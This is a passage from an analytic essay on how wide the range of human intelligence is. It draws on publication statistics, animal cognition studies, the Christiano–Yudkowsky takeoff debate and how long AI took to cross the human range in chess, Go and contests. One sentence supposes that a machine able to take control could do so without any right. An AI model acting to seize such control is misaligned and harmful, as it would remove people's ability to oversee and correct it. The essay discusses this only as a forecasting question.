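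Failure at any hurdle means no paper, so the chance of publishing is the product of the eight separate chances. The blog The Incidental Economist notes that multiplying them assumes that success at one hurdle does not affect the chance of success at another.

Suppose one researcher has a 60% chance of clearing each of the eight hurdles and another has a 90% chance. Of a hundred projects, the first will publish about 1.7 (100 × 0.6⁸) and the second about 43 (100 × 0.9⁸). The second publishes 25.6 times as many, despite being only 1.5 times as likely to clear each hurdle. A very low chance at just one hurdle can also outweigh high chances at the others, so a brilliant researcher who almost never submits anything will publish almost nothing.

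The example assumes that the second researcher is better at everything, and few people are. If the eight abilities were unrelated, only one person in 256 would be above the median in all of them. The correlation between the abilities therefore affects how much wider the range of results is than the range of each ability.

Logarithms make this possible to calculate, because they turn a product into a sum. Assume that the logarithm of each ability follows a bell curve, that all eight have the same spread, and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. If the ratio between the 2nd and 999th person in a thousand is *r* for each ability, the ratio for the product of *n* abilities is

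*r* raised to the power √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With eight abilities and ratios like those that Wechsler found, this gives:

| Correlation between abilities | Power | Range in results if each ratio is 2 | Range in results if each ratio is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 4.98 | 32 | 96 |
| 1 | 8 | 256 | 1,526 |

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so the middle row is more realistic than the top or bottom one, though its value of 0.3 is only an illustration. That row puts the range in results between 32 and 96 times, which includes Shockley's figure of fifty. Wechsler's small ratios and Shockley's large one can therefore both be correct, since Wechsler mostly measured simple capacities and Shockley counted the results of many capacities working together.

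Multiplying abilities together widens the gaps around the human range as well as the range itself, so it does not by itself make the range wide by comparison. A machine twice as good as the best human at each of eight multiplying abilities would produce 256 times as much. If multiplication raises every ratio to the same power, all the gaps on a logarithmic line grow by the same factor and their relative sizes stay the same. But on a line that shows output directly, the gaps at the top grow most. That favours Hofstadter's picture, with Einstein far to the right of other people, but it also puts a machine somewhat better than Einstein even further to the right.

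Large differences in output can also arise without any difference in ability. Early success brings a researcher money, students and attention, which make later success easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Suppose two equally able researchers start with the same output, but an early grant lets one increase it by 15% a year while the other manages 5%. After twenty years, the first will be producing about six times as much as the second. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues used cumulative advantage to explain productivity in 229 datasets, with more than 600,000 observations from research, sport, politics, sales and other occupations. The distributions they describe are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce far more than a bell curve would allow.

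Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, goes further and says that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time are not useful for explaining how much scholars publish. This may be partly because universities have already selected scholars for intellect, which leaves less variation to explain. Still, paper counts reflect a good deal of luck and circumstance, which weakens them as evidence that the human range is wide.

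### Alexander's explanations

Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument "really convincing". He wrote his 2017 post because AI Impacts had shown that programs take decades to get from mediocre to the best human play, and he would have expected less time if the human range were narrow. He considered several ways to reconcile the argument with this finding, and each one changes what we can infer from the similarity of human brains.

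One explanation, which he took from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, is that harmful mutations leave people at varying distances below the best a human brain can do. Each generation adds new mutations and natural selection removes old ones, so the number settles where the two rates balance. Suppose each person is born with one new mutation that harms the brain, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones in each generation. The average person will then carry 100. The number varies by chance, so the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand will be about 58 mutations apart. If each mutation reduces ability by 1%, the abler of the two will be about 1.8 times as able as the other. If each reduces it by 5%, and selection still removes them at the same rate, the ratio will be nearly 20.

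These numbers are invented, but they show that mutations can explain why a range exists without determining its width. Alexander similarly objected that mutations might account for the differences between people, but the gap between a mouse and an average person could still be immeasurably greater.

AI Impacts applies the same mechanism to AI. Breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it work worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. If the least able humans are like machines with some broken pieces, their closeness in design to the most able doesn't mean engineers could quickly get from one level to the other. A repairer with a working copy can see what to fix, but AI researchers have no blueprint of Einstein's brain.

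Another possibility is that human brains are powerful but poorly suited to tasks like chess. Most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads, though they can catch a ball, which takes fast, complicated calculation. Alexander compares the brain to an expensive gaming computer locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. A player can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will manage only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. People who are good at chess may have found a way to use more of their brain's power on it, which would fit chess masters' descriptions of simply seeing patterns on the board.

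If that is right, people should differ little at tasks the brain evolved to do and a great deal at recently invented ones. The contrast between Shockley's papers and his mile runners fits this, but Wechsler's ratios don't clearly support it. Card sorting is a recent invention, yet its ratio is about the same as the ratio for body weight and only slightly larger than the one for the high jump.

Alexander himself raised driving as a counterexample, because it uses abilities that evolution did give us, such as recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst and the best human drivers, which suggested that the human range is wide even in driving. But a stall doesn't show how far apart good and bad drivers are, since it may only mean that research is going slowly.

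Alexander also considered whether a machine might seem to spend a long time in the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has fast reflexes and never gets lost, but it may cope badly with ice or an animal in the road. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people still played some kinds of position better than computers did. Such uneven ability would explain slow progress by AI even if the human range were narrow. He still found it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a human level. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which would make the coincidence much less surprising.

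Alexander thought that a very wide human range best explained the data. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is well above the chimp, but most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. He suggested that humans may account for most of the variation in brainpower among animals, as whales do for size. Two kinds of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

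Alexander's evidence for this vivid comparison was weak. He used brain volume as a rough substitute for intelligence and said that the largest and smallest brains in a sample of 46 men differed by about as much as the smallest did from a chimp's, but by his own figures the men differed by 450 cubic centimetres and the gap down to a chimp was between 550 and 775. A more serious problem is that brain volume correlates only weakly with test scores, so the man with the smallest brain may well have been cleverer than the man with the largest. Alexander added that most harmful mutations probably make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, in which case volume would understate how much people differ.

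Alexander saw that a wide human range could have two opposite implications for AI. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the level of a chimp might need another fifty to pass Einstein. But evolution produced this enormous range in a short time, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. In that case, AI could cross even a wide range quickly.

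### Ability and training

A reader of Alexander's post suggested another explanation, that the largest differences between people come from what they have learned. An adult does far better than a newborn baby on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, because the baby can't yet tell one shape from another. Adults have learned to group points into edges and edges into shapes, and physicists have also learned to group symbols into ideas. Psychologists call this "chunking".

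Chunking can greatly reduce the number of lines of play a chess player has to examine. If each position offers 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 lines. A player who has learned to recognise the three moves worth considering has to examine only 81. By examining 810,000 lines, that player could look twelve moves ahead. Two people with equally fast brains could therefore play at very different levels. Alexander replied that one person can also do far better than another on a task that both understand, and gave Raven's matrices as his example.

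Reading shows how much training can do across a whole population. A thousand years ago the median adult could not read, and today the median adult can, although human brains have the same parts and people have almost the same genes as they did then. Learning to read changes the connections in a person's brain without adding any new parts. Similarly, an artificial neural network can perform very differently after training even though its architecture is the same.

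An adult who never went to school may look closer to a chimp than to a novelist on a writing test, but the result would show little about what the adult could have learned. IQ tests don't entirely avoid this problem. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects to Wechsler's use of "capacity" as a synonym for "ability". A car boot's capacity is how many suitcases it could hold, whereas an IQ score is more like the number in it now. Turkheimer was still looking for a good example of a tester who could pick out someone with poor results and show that they had the potential to do much better.

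A fairer comparison would give everyone the same training and measure how fast they learn. Wechsler's substitution test comes close, since it measures how well people learn something few have practised, and its ratio of 3.81 is the largest in the table. AI Impacts' example of pupils who need ten times as much work to pass their classes suggests a larger difference, though some of those pupils will have started with less preparation. By either figure, people differ much more in learning than in height, but less than Shockley's researchers differed in the number of papers they published.

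People who learn quickly also often choose to practise more. Someone who learns four times as fast as a classmate and studies five times as long learns twenty times as much. If ability led to the extra study, it is unclear whether to count the difference in ability as twentyfold or fourfold. AI Impacts suggests that training may matter less for general intelligence than for board games. If so, the decades that game programs took to go from beginner to champion would overstate how long AI needs to cross the human range in general intelligence.

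## Mice, chimpanzees and humans on one line

Training also complicates comparisons between species, since an adult human has had years of teaching that no chimpanzee gets. But we need to know whether mice, chimps and humans belong in that order before we ask how far apart chimps and humans are.

### Rungs and branches

The order is much older than Yudkowsky's diagram. Aristotle ranked living things by their degree of perfection, with humans at the top, and the ranking became known as the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. Psychologists still relied on it in the mid-twentieth century. Marino (2024) quotes the influential American psychologist Harry Harlow, who expected in 1958 that animals' abilities on learning tasks would roughly match "their positions on the phylogenetic scale".

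In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that no such scale exists. As Macphail (1987) explains in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, evolution produced a branching tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Mice did not turn into chimps, or chimps into humans, so a row of living species can't show the stages that intelligence passed through. Dewey (2007), an introductory psychology text, says such a row encourages people to assume that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and that a smart monkey might think like a dull human.

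Researchers can rank species by a trait they have measured, even though the evolutionary tree doesn't supply the order. Giraffes are taller than horses, though neither descends from the other. Some comparative psychologists replied to Hodos and Campbell that species can likewise reach higher or lower grades of intelligence without forming a single line of descent. Greenberg defends a modified scale of this kind.

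Macphail accepted that we can reasonably call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems. But he added that the two may have developed their abilities along different paths, in which case the less able species is not an earlier stage of the more able one. The same caution applies to Bostrom's story of an AI that reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimp, then the village idiot. A program that could write essays before it could cross a cluttered room would be labelled human-level without first having had all the abilities of a mouse.

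### The hypothesis that animals do not differ

A ranking therefore has to come from tests, and for a long time the tests gave little support for one. In serial reversal learning, an animal learns which of two objects brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches which one does. Jensen (1971) reported that rats learn faster with each switch while fish take as long every time, and he saw this as part of a hierarchy of learning abilities. But according to Macphail, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman later retracted his conclusion that goldfish never improve at the task. Even before the retraction, Bitterman's results did not fit a simple ladder, because his turtles performed like rats on spatial problems and like fish on visual ones.

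Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. A species may fail a test because it cannot see the objects well, cannot make the required movement or does not want the reward enough. Psychologists call these contextual variables. Macphail proposed that until someone ruled them out, his colleagues should adopt the null hypothesis that a goldfish, a mouse and a chimp are equally intelligent. He made an exception for humans, whose superior intelligence he attributed to an inborn device for acquiring language. A ladder based on his view would have only two marks, one for people and one for every other vertebrate.

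Macphail would not accept a ranking of species until experimenters consistently reported that certain species failed certain tasks. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called this unfair because such failures are hard to publish. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists, especially when an experiment has only a few animals.

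Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) returned to the hypothesis in an editorial, also called *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, that introduced a collection of new papers. Nearly all the papers agreed with Macphail that animals do not differ in kind. Pigeons can eventually do about as well as primates on some tasks involving number or the spelling of words. But most of the papers found differences of degree, such as faster learning or more flexible use of an ability. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) argues that species differ mainly in how far an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables, so two species may both be able to solve a problem, but one of them needs a much more carefully arranged test. The order claim requires only differences of degree, provided they run in the same direction on most tasks.

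### One ability across many primates

Among primates, they mostly do. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of experiments on 24 genera, from mouse lemurs to gorillas. They chose primates because most of them rely on sight and have capable hands, so the same tests are reasonably fair to all of them. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as working out which of several crossed strings is tied to a piece of food. For each experiment, Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera, and they then fitted a model with three parts:

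performance = general ability of the genus + its aptitude for that kind of problem + error

General ability alone correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between two genera, or 85%, where guessing would get about half. Adding special aptitudes did not increase the number of correct predictions. The great apes ranked above every other group, although macaques beat all three genera of great apes in one learning test.

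The 85% figure is somewhat inflated, because Deaner and colleagues fitted the model to the same comparisons that it then predicted. They also left out tests on which no genera differed, and none of their tests measured social abilities. Even so, allowing for special aptitudes did not improve the predictions, which is hard to explain if each primate is merely good at its own particular tasks. Deaner and colleagues still think it is a mistake to rank animals on a single scale of intelligence. They claim only that some primates have one or more abilities that help in many kinds of situations.

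The study includes no mice or humans, and its data are ranks, which can't show how large any gap is. The spacing in its model comes from an assumption that general ability follows a bell curve across genera. Test publishers space out IQ scores in much the same way.

Brain size doesn't supply the missing distances either, because animals rank differently depending on whether it is corrected for body size. *Bigger is smarter* (2007) reports Deaner's later finding that overall brain size predicts intelligence better than the corrected measure. But an elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three or four times as much as a human's, and Deaner admitted in a Grand Valley State University news item that it is hard to imagine elephants and whales being smarter than we are. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a body of its size. *The elephant brain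 in numbers* gives humans a quotient of 7 or 8, the highest of any species, and the African elephant only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel.

Another line of research compares individuals of the same species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review studies of rodents and primates in which animals that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as people do. They warn that researchers still have to establish, particularly for primates, that this pattern reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. Even if it does, the pattern among mice shows only that some mice are cleverer than others. Ranking chimps above mice requires the pattern to hold between species. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, report that most studies have found it both within and among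 groups of primates.

Human researchers also choose the tests. According to a paper summarised in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition*, comparative psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people. Some birds hide food and remember exceptionally well where they put it. If most of the tests measured that kind of memory, these birds could rank above the apes.

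### Apes and two-year-olds

The gap between chimps and humans has at least two possible explanations. People may be better at every kind of thinking, or they may have an advantage in a few social abilities that let them learn the rest from each other. To test these explanations, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared chimps, orangutans and German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The children had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar amount on every kind of task.

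Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. The six social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture that showed where a reward was, and solving a problem after watching someone else do it.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Correct on physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
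| Correct on social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and the chimps did equally well overall on the physical tasks. The chimps did better when containers changed places, when they had to add quantities together, and when they needed the stick. The children did better at following a reward that moved out of sight and at three tasks about cause and effect. The children also beat both apes on five of the six social tasks.

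Herrmann and colleagues caution that the percentages mean little, because a subject could get some tasks right a third or half of the time by guessing. Comparing species on the same tasks is more reliable. The social tasks may still have favoured the children, because all the experimenters were human and only the apes had to understand another species. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

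Age also limits what we can conclude. The chimps were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their mental development ahead of them. An adult human would do far better than either group on harder physical problems. The experiment shows that this advantage has not yet appeared at two and a half, but not how much of it later comes from a maturing brain and how much from years of teaching.

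### Ayumu's memory

In one memory experiment, a chimp seemed to outperform adult humans. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught six chimps to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared briefly and then turned into white squares, which the subject had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too short for anyone to look around the screen.

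Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with a young chimp called Ayumu and his mother, Ai. The students got worse as the display time got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they were right only about 38% of the time, according to Silberberg and Kearns (2009). Ayumu's accuracy barely changed, and he clearly beat the students at the two shorter durations. Ai scored below the human average. Interviewed for Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that our ancestors gave up this kind of memory in exchange for language and other higher abilities.

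Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Each chimp did ten sessions of the final test, while each student did one, and Ayumu had been working with numerals on a touch screen since he was four. Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice, and both reached his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson later trained two students who substantially outperformed him. Collins quotes their criticism in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* to correct his earlier post, which had declared the chimps the winners.

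That leaves no human deficit for Matsuzawa's trade-off to explain. But the result still fits poorly with a line that puts chimps far below the least able human, because a young chimp could do as well as university students on a difficult memory test when both had practiced. The psychologist Elizabeth Brannon, quoted in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, thought the experiments showed a major similarity between the species.

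### Knowledge that accumulates

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that children's early social skills help them acquire all the others, and that a child growing up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more broadly that people owe their success mainly to skills and knowledge accumulated over generations, many of which no individual could have worked out alone.

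Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people knew how to make safe. The explorers had normal human brains but did not know the full method of preparing the fern, and they starved to death despite eating a good deal of it.

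A small difference in how well a species passes on what it knows can produce a very large difference in how much it knows. Suppose that each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share of the techniques it inherited or invented. The total will settle at 1 ÷ (1 − share):

| Share passed on | Techniques in use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Every generation in the table is equally inventive. Raising the share from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of techniques by ten, and if nothing were lost, the number would grow forever.

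The human labels on the line therefore reflect both what a human brain can work out and what other people have handed down. Much of the gap between a chimp and an engineer comes from what the engineer learned from teachers and earlier generations. The gap would be smaller if we compared the chimp with a person who had to invent everything alone.

Culture can't explain the whole gap, though. Chimps that grow up among people don't learn to speak or read as children do, so the two minds differ in how much culture they can absorb. Culture also isn't unique to people. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) concludes that evidence from chimps and orangutans supports the idea that culture makes an animal smarter. On Henrich's account, humans still rank above chimps, but the distance between them is a poor measure of how much better a human brain is.

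### From chimpanzees to AI

Some people use the step from chimp to human as a precedent when they forecast AI. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimp's, yet humans have built cities and been to the Moon. If a modest change to a brain had such large effects, they argue, a modest change to an AI might turn a system of little use into a very powerful one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected this inference in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimps are bad at technology because evolution was hardly selecting for it. Natural selection favoured chimps that were good at living as chimps, and humans are better at those tasks by a much smaller margin. A few simple changes could therefore have made chimps far better at inventing things or passing on knowledge, but there was no particular selection pressure for those changes to happen earlier. AI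 developers, by contrast, try at every stage to make their systems useful. They should find such simple improvements as they go, so a mediocre system ought to come before a powerful one, and progress should look fairly continuous.

Christiano's objection applies well to the table above. A species under little pressure to improve its copying could stay at 50% for millions of years, then gain knowledge rapidly once selection began to favour better copying. A company that earned money from every extra technique would start working on copying at once.

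In a written discussion, Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, disagreed about how far the human precedent applies to AI (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Ngo had once found it fairly compelling. He changed his mind because he thought the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that will not recur when companies train AIs. People had no other intelligent species to learn from, so they had to build their culture from nothing. Ngo also expected AI's effect on the world to be smoother because people can do whatever an AI can't yet do.

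Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages that humans lacked. Human brains don't "scale and mesh", he argued, but a developer may be able to run more and more of an AI and connect the parts far more closely than people can connect by talking. Ngo replied that it was quite hard at the time to improve a neural network by giving it more computation while it was running. His reply is now out of date, because developers have routinely got better answers by letting models compute for longer since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024.

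Yudkowsky also drew a different lesson from the role of culture, which he saw as an example in human history of the thresholds that complicated systems often contain. He thought it was a mistake to treat this as a strange event that could happen only to humans. In his view, AI seems likely to develop smoothly only because we don't yet know its history, and we should expect some odd thresholds there too.

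This is a fair reason not to assume a smooth path, but it's a weak basis for the speed claim. It leaves open what the thresholds are and whether any lies near the human range. A threshold well below the village idiot or far above Einstein wouldn't affect how quickly AI passes between them. Christiano's argument also has a gap, because developers can only pursue improvements they have thought of, and they might miss an important one for years. The chimp precedent shows that small changes to a mind can have huge effects, but it gives little idea of how often that will happen when engineers are looking for such changes.

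### Ranking minds and ranking people

Some critics object to the ladder because people have used such rankings against each other. European writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often extended the scale of nature to human races and put other peoples between the apes and themselves. In the early twentieth century, American psychologists also used "idiot" as an official category for adults with a mental age below three, with "imbecile" and "moron" as the next grades up. Some American states sterilised people whom officials had put in these categories.

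The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that this history still affects discussions of AI. Men used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling women, and colonial powers used them to justify ruling other peoples. Cave suggests that those who associate intelligence with the right to dominate will naturally fear a machine more intelligent than themselves. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AI today.

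The prejudice of the people behind a measure doesn't determine whether it is valid. Shockley's support for eugenics did not change the number of papers his colleagues published. Broca's belief that men were more intelligent than women was wrong because it didn't fit the evidence, and it would have been just as wrong had he not been prejudiced. The validity of Deaner's comparisons of monkeys and apes also depends on the experiments.

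The history is still a reason to check more carefully who chose the tasks and who benefits from the ranking, since earlier scientists so often found what suited them. Cave's point about domination also holds despite the reply, because even a valid ranking would not give the minds at the top a right to rule those below. But a machine with the ability to take control could do so without any right to, so the fear of such a machine could be well founded even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from.

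## How long AI took to cross the human range

AI's own record tests the speed claim more directly than the step from chimp to human does. At several tasks, programs have already gone from the level of a weak human to that of the best, and we can look up how long that took. Alexander put dates on the claim in his 2017 post on Slate Star Codex. He wrote that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, then for all we know it could reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

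The image puts the village idiot beside Einstein because their brains have nearly the same design. The forecast needs a further premise, that researchers cross small differences in design quickly and large ones slowly.

There are good reasons to doubt this premise. AI researchers build systems quite different from a human brain, so even when one performs about as well as a village idiot, the small difference between two human brains isn't a measure of how much the system must change to match Einstein. Similar designs can also be years apart. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Both are transformers, a kind of neural network, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Much of the improvement came from more data and computing power, which took time and money to assemble.

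If distance on the long line represents development time, AI should spend a long time below the human range and very little inside it.

### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks. The last two columns show how long AI took to get from the first attempt to the bottom of the human range, and from there to the top.

| Task | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Years from first attempt to start | Years across |
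|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 0 | 49 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | 19 or fewer | 30 or more |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 5 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 0 | 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below experts | 2016 | unknown | 20, for the top part only |
| Labelling images | 2012 | 2015 | 14 or more | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the start of the crossing in 1957 and the end in 2006. The start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program with an Elo rating of about 800 that year but gives no source. This was probably the Bernstein program, the first that could play a complete game. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, when the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was at 2,851. Deep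 Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't count this because winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall.

A rating of 800 is a beginner's, and beginners are weak mostly because they haven't practised. The ladder image is about differences in intelligence, so it may be fairer to start with people who have played for years without getting very good. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on the Swedish list in 1984, Novag Super Constellation, had a rating of 1,631, about that of a club player. According to the same post, Shredder 9 passed human level in 2005. Starting in 1984 shortens the crossing to 21 years, which is still far longer than a forecast of a day would allow.

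*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. Grace could not find good early records, because programs rarely played in human tournaments. The crossing ended in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are little evidence of who is better, but that October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke Jie had faced. Grace reasons that if the earlier version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one could win more than half. The threshold is 11% because the Elo formula multiplies the odds, and 11 to 89 times 89 to 11 gives even odds.

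Go also shows how much the measured crossing time depends on the starting point. In an earlier essay, Alexander had cited the game as evidence for a fast crossing. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone handicap in its favour, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Those six months cover only the top of the human range, from professional to champion, while the climb from beginner to professional had taken almost thirty years.

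*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures from February 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television a program that could easily beat novices. It ends with Chinook, which drew six games against the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him, so it may not have been quite as good as the best human. AI Impacts calls its data somewhat unreliable, but estimates that the crossing still took 33 years if programs didn't reach beginner level until 1961.

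The dates for the computer game StarCraft are less certain. Korzekwa (2020) dates the start of the crossing to the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs told him they could have written one then that would beat a new player. He dates the end to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa, who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. MaNa was not the best player in the world, and AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II. Korzekwa also notes that the comparison with humans depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

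Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by diabetes, which doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs with eye specialists on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes they clear. The specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A program from 1996 scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Google's program of late 2016 scored 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson describes the time to cross the human range as about ten years, but the dates she gives are twenty years apart.

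This is only part of a crossing, because nobody tested the 1996 program against untrained people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later attempt to answer AI Impacts' question, had the same problem, because for some tasks researchers have compared programs only with experts. The end point is also doubtful, because a program can match specialists on one set of photographs and fall short on photographs from another clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

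AI crossed the human range unusually fast in image labelling. In the ImageNet task, a person or program gets five guesses at what is in a photograph. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. In 2015 another network got 95.5% right, against 94.9% for a human who had practised on hundreds of images. By these figures the crossing took three years, but five people are a small sample, and hardly anyone trains seriously at ImageNet, so we don't know how well the best human could do.

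None of these crossings took days or months. In all four games, programs spent little time below the human range and decades inside it, the reverse of the proportions on the long line. Only image labelling matches the long line's proportions. The choice of tasks partly explains the short times below the range, but not the long times inside it. A mouse can't play chess, so there is no mouse level for a program to spend years at, and a program that knows the rules is already near the level of a human beginner.

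### Crossing times for language models

Most of these programs could do only one thing, and small teams built many of them. Companies spend far more to train language models on huge amounts of text, and these models have crossed parts of the human range much faster.

| Task | Earlier level | Later level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | March 2023: below the 5th percentile of contestants | September 2025: all 12 problems in the university world final | 2.5 years |
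| Mathematical olympiads | March 2025: poor results on the American olympiad | July 2025: gold medal at the international olympiad | 4 months, but not to the top |
| Forecasting | 2024: about level with the general public | October 2025: still behind the best human forecasters | more than a year, unfinished |

The programming row comes closest to a full crossing. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the model a rating of 392 on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Two and a half years later, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved eleven. The two contests use different measures, and a human team is three students sharing one computer, whereas a company can run many attempts in parallel. Even so, these systems went from near the bottom of the range of people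 who enter programming contests to about the top. The weakest of those people are already much better at programming than most adults.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for teams of school pupils, with six problems over two days. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved four of the six. In March 2025 language models did badly on the American olympiad, which is about as hard. But by July, models from both Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools and no internet.

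Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives reasons to discount the apparent speed of those four months. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level Chen had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000, and no model found the right answer. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and one of Google's language models had solved one rated 30 in May. So the 2025 contest had almost no problems between what AI could already solve and what was far beyond it. Epoch AI saw the real advance as reliability, since each model had a single submission and its five proofs contained no logical gaps.

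The models also scored below the best contestants, a few of whom got full marks. The contestants are pupils who represent their countries at mathematics, so the contest covers only a small part of the human range, far above the village idiot.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which models and people put probabilities on future events. In 2024 the best models were roughly level with the general public. By October 2025 they had passed the public but still trailed superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. The institute projected at that time that the best models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

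### Open-ended research

As of late 2026, research is still the area where people disagree most about whether AI has crossed the human range. A scientist has to choose the problem and judge whether the result is worth having, which are two of Shockley's eight hurdles, whereas a contest supplies the problem, a time limit and a marking scheme.

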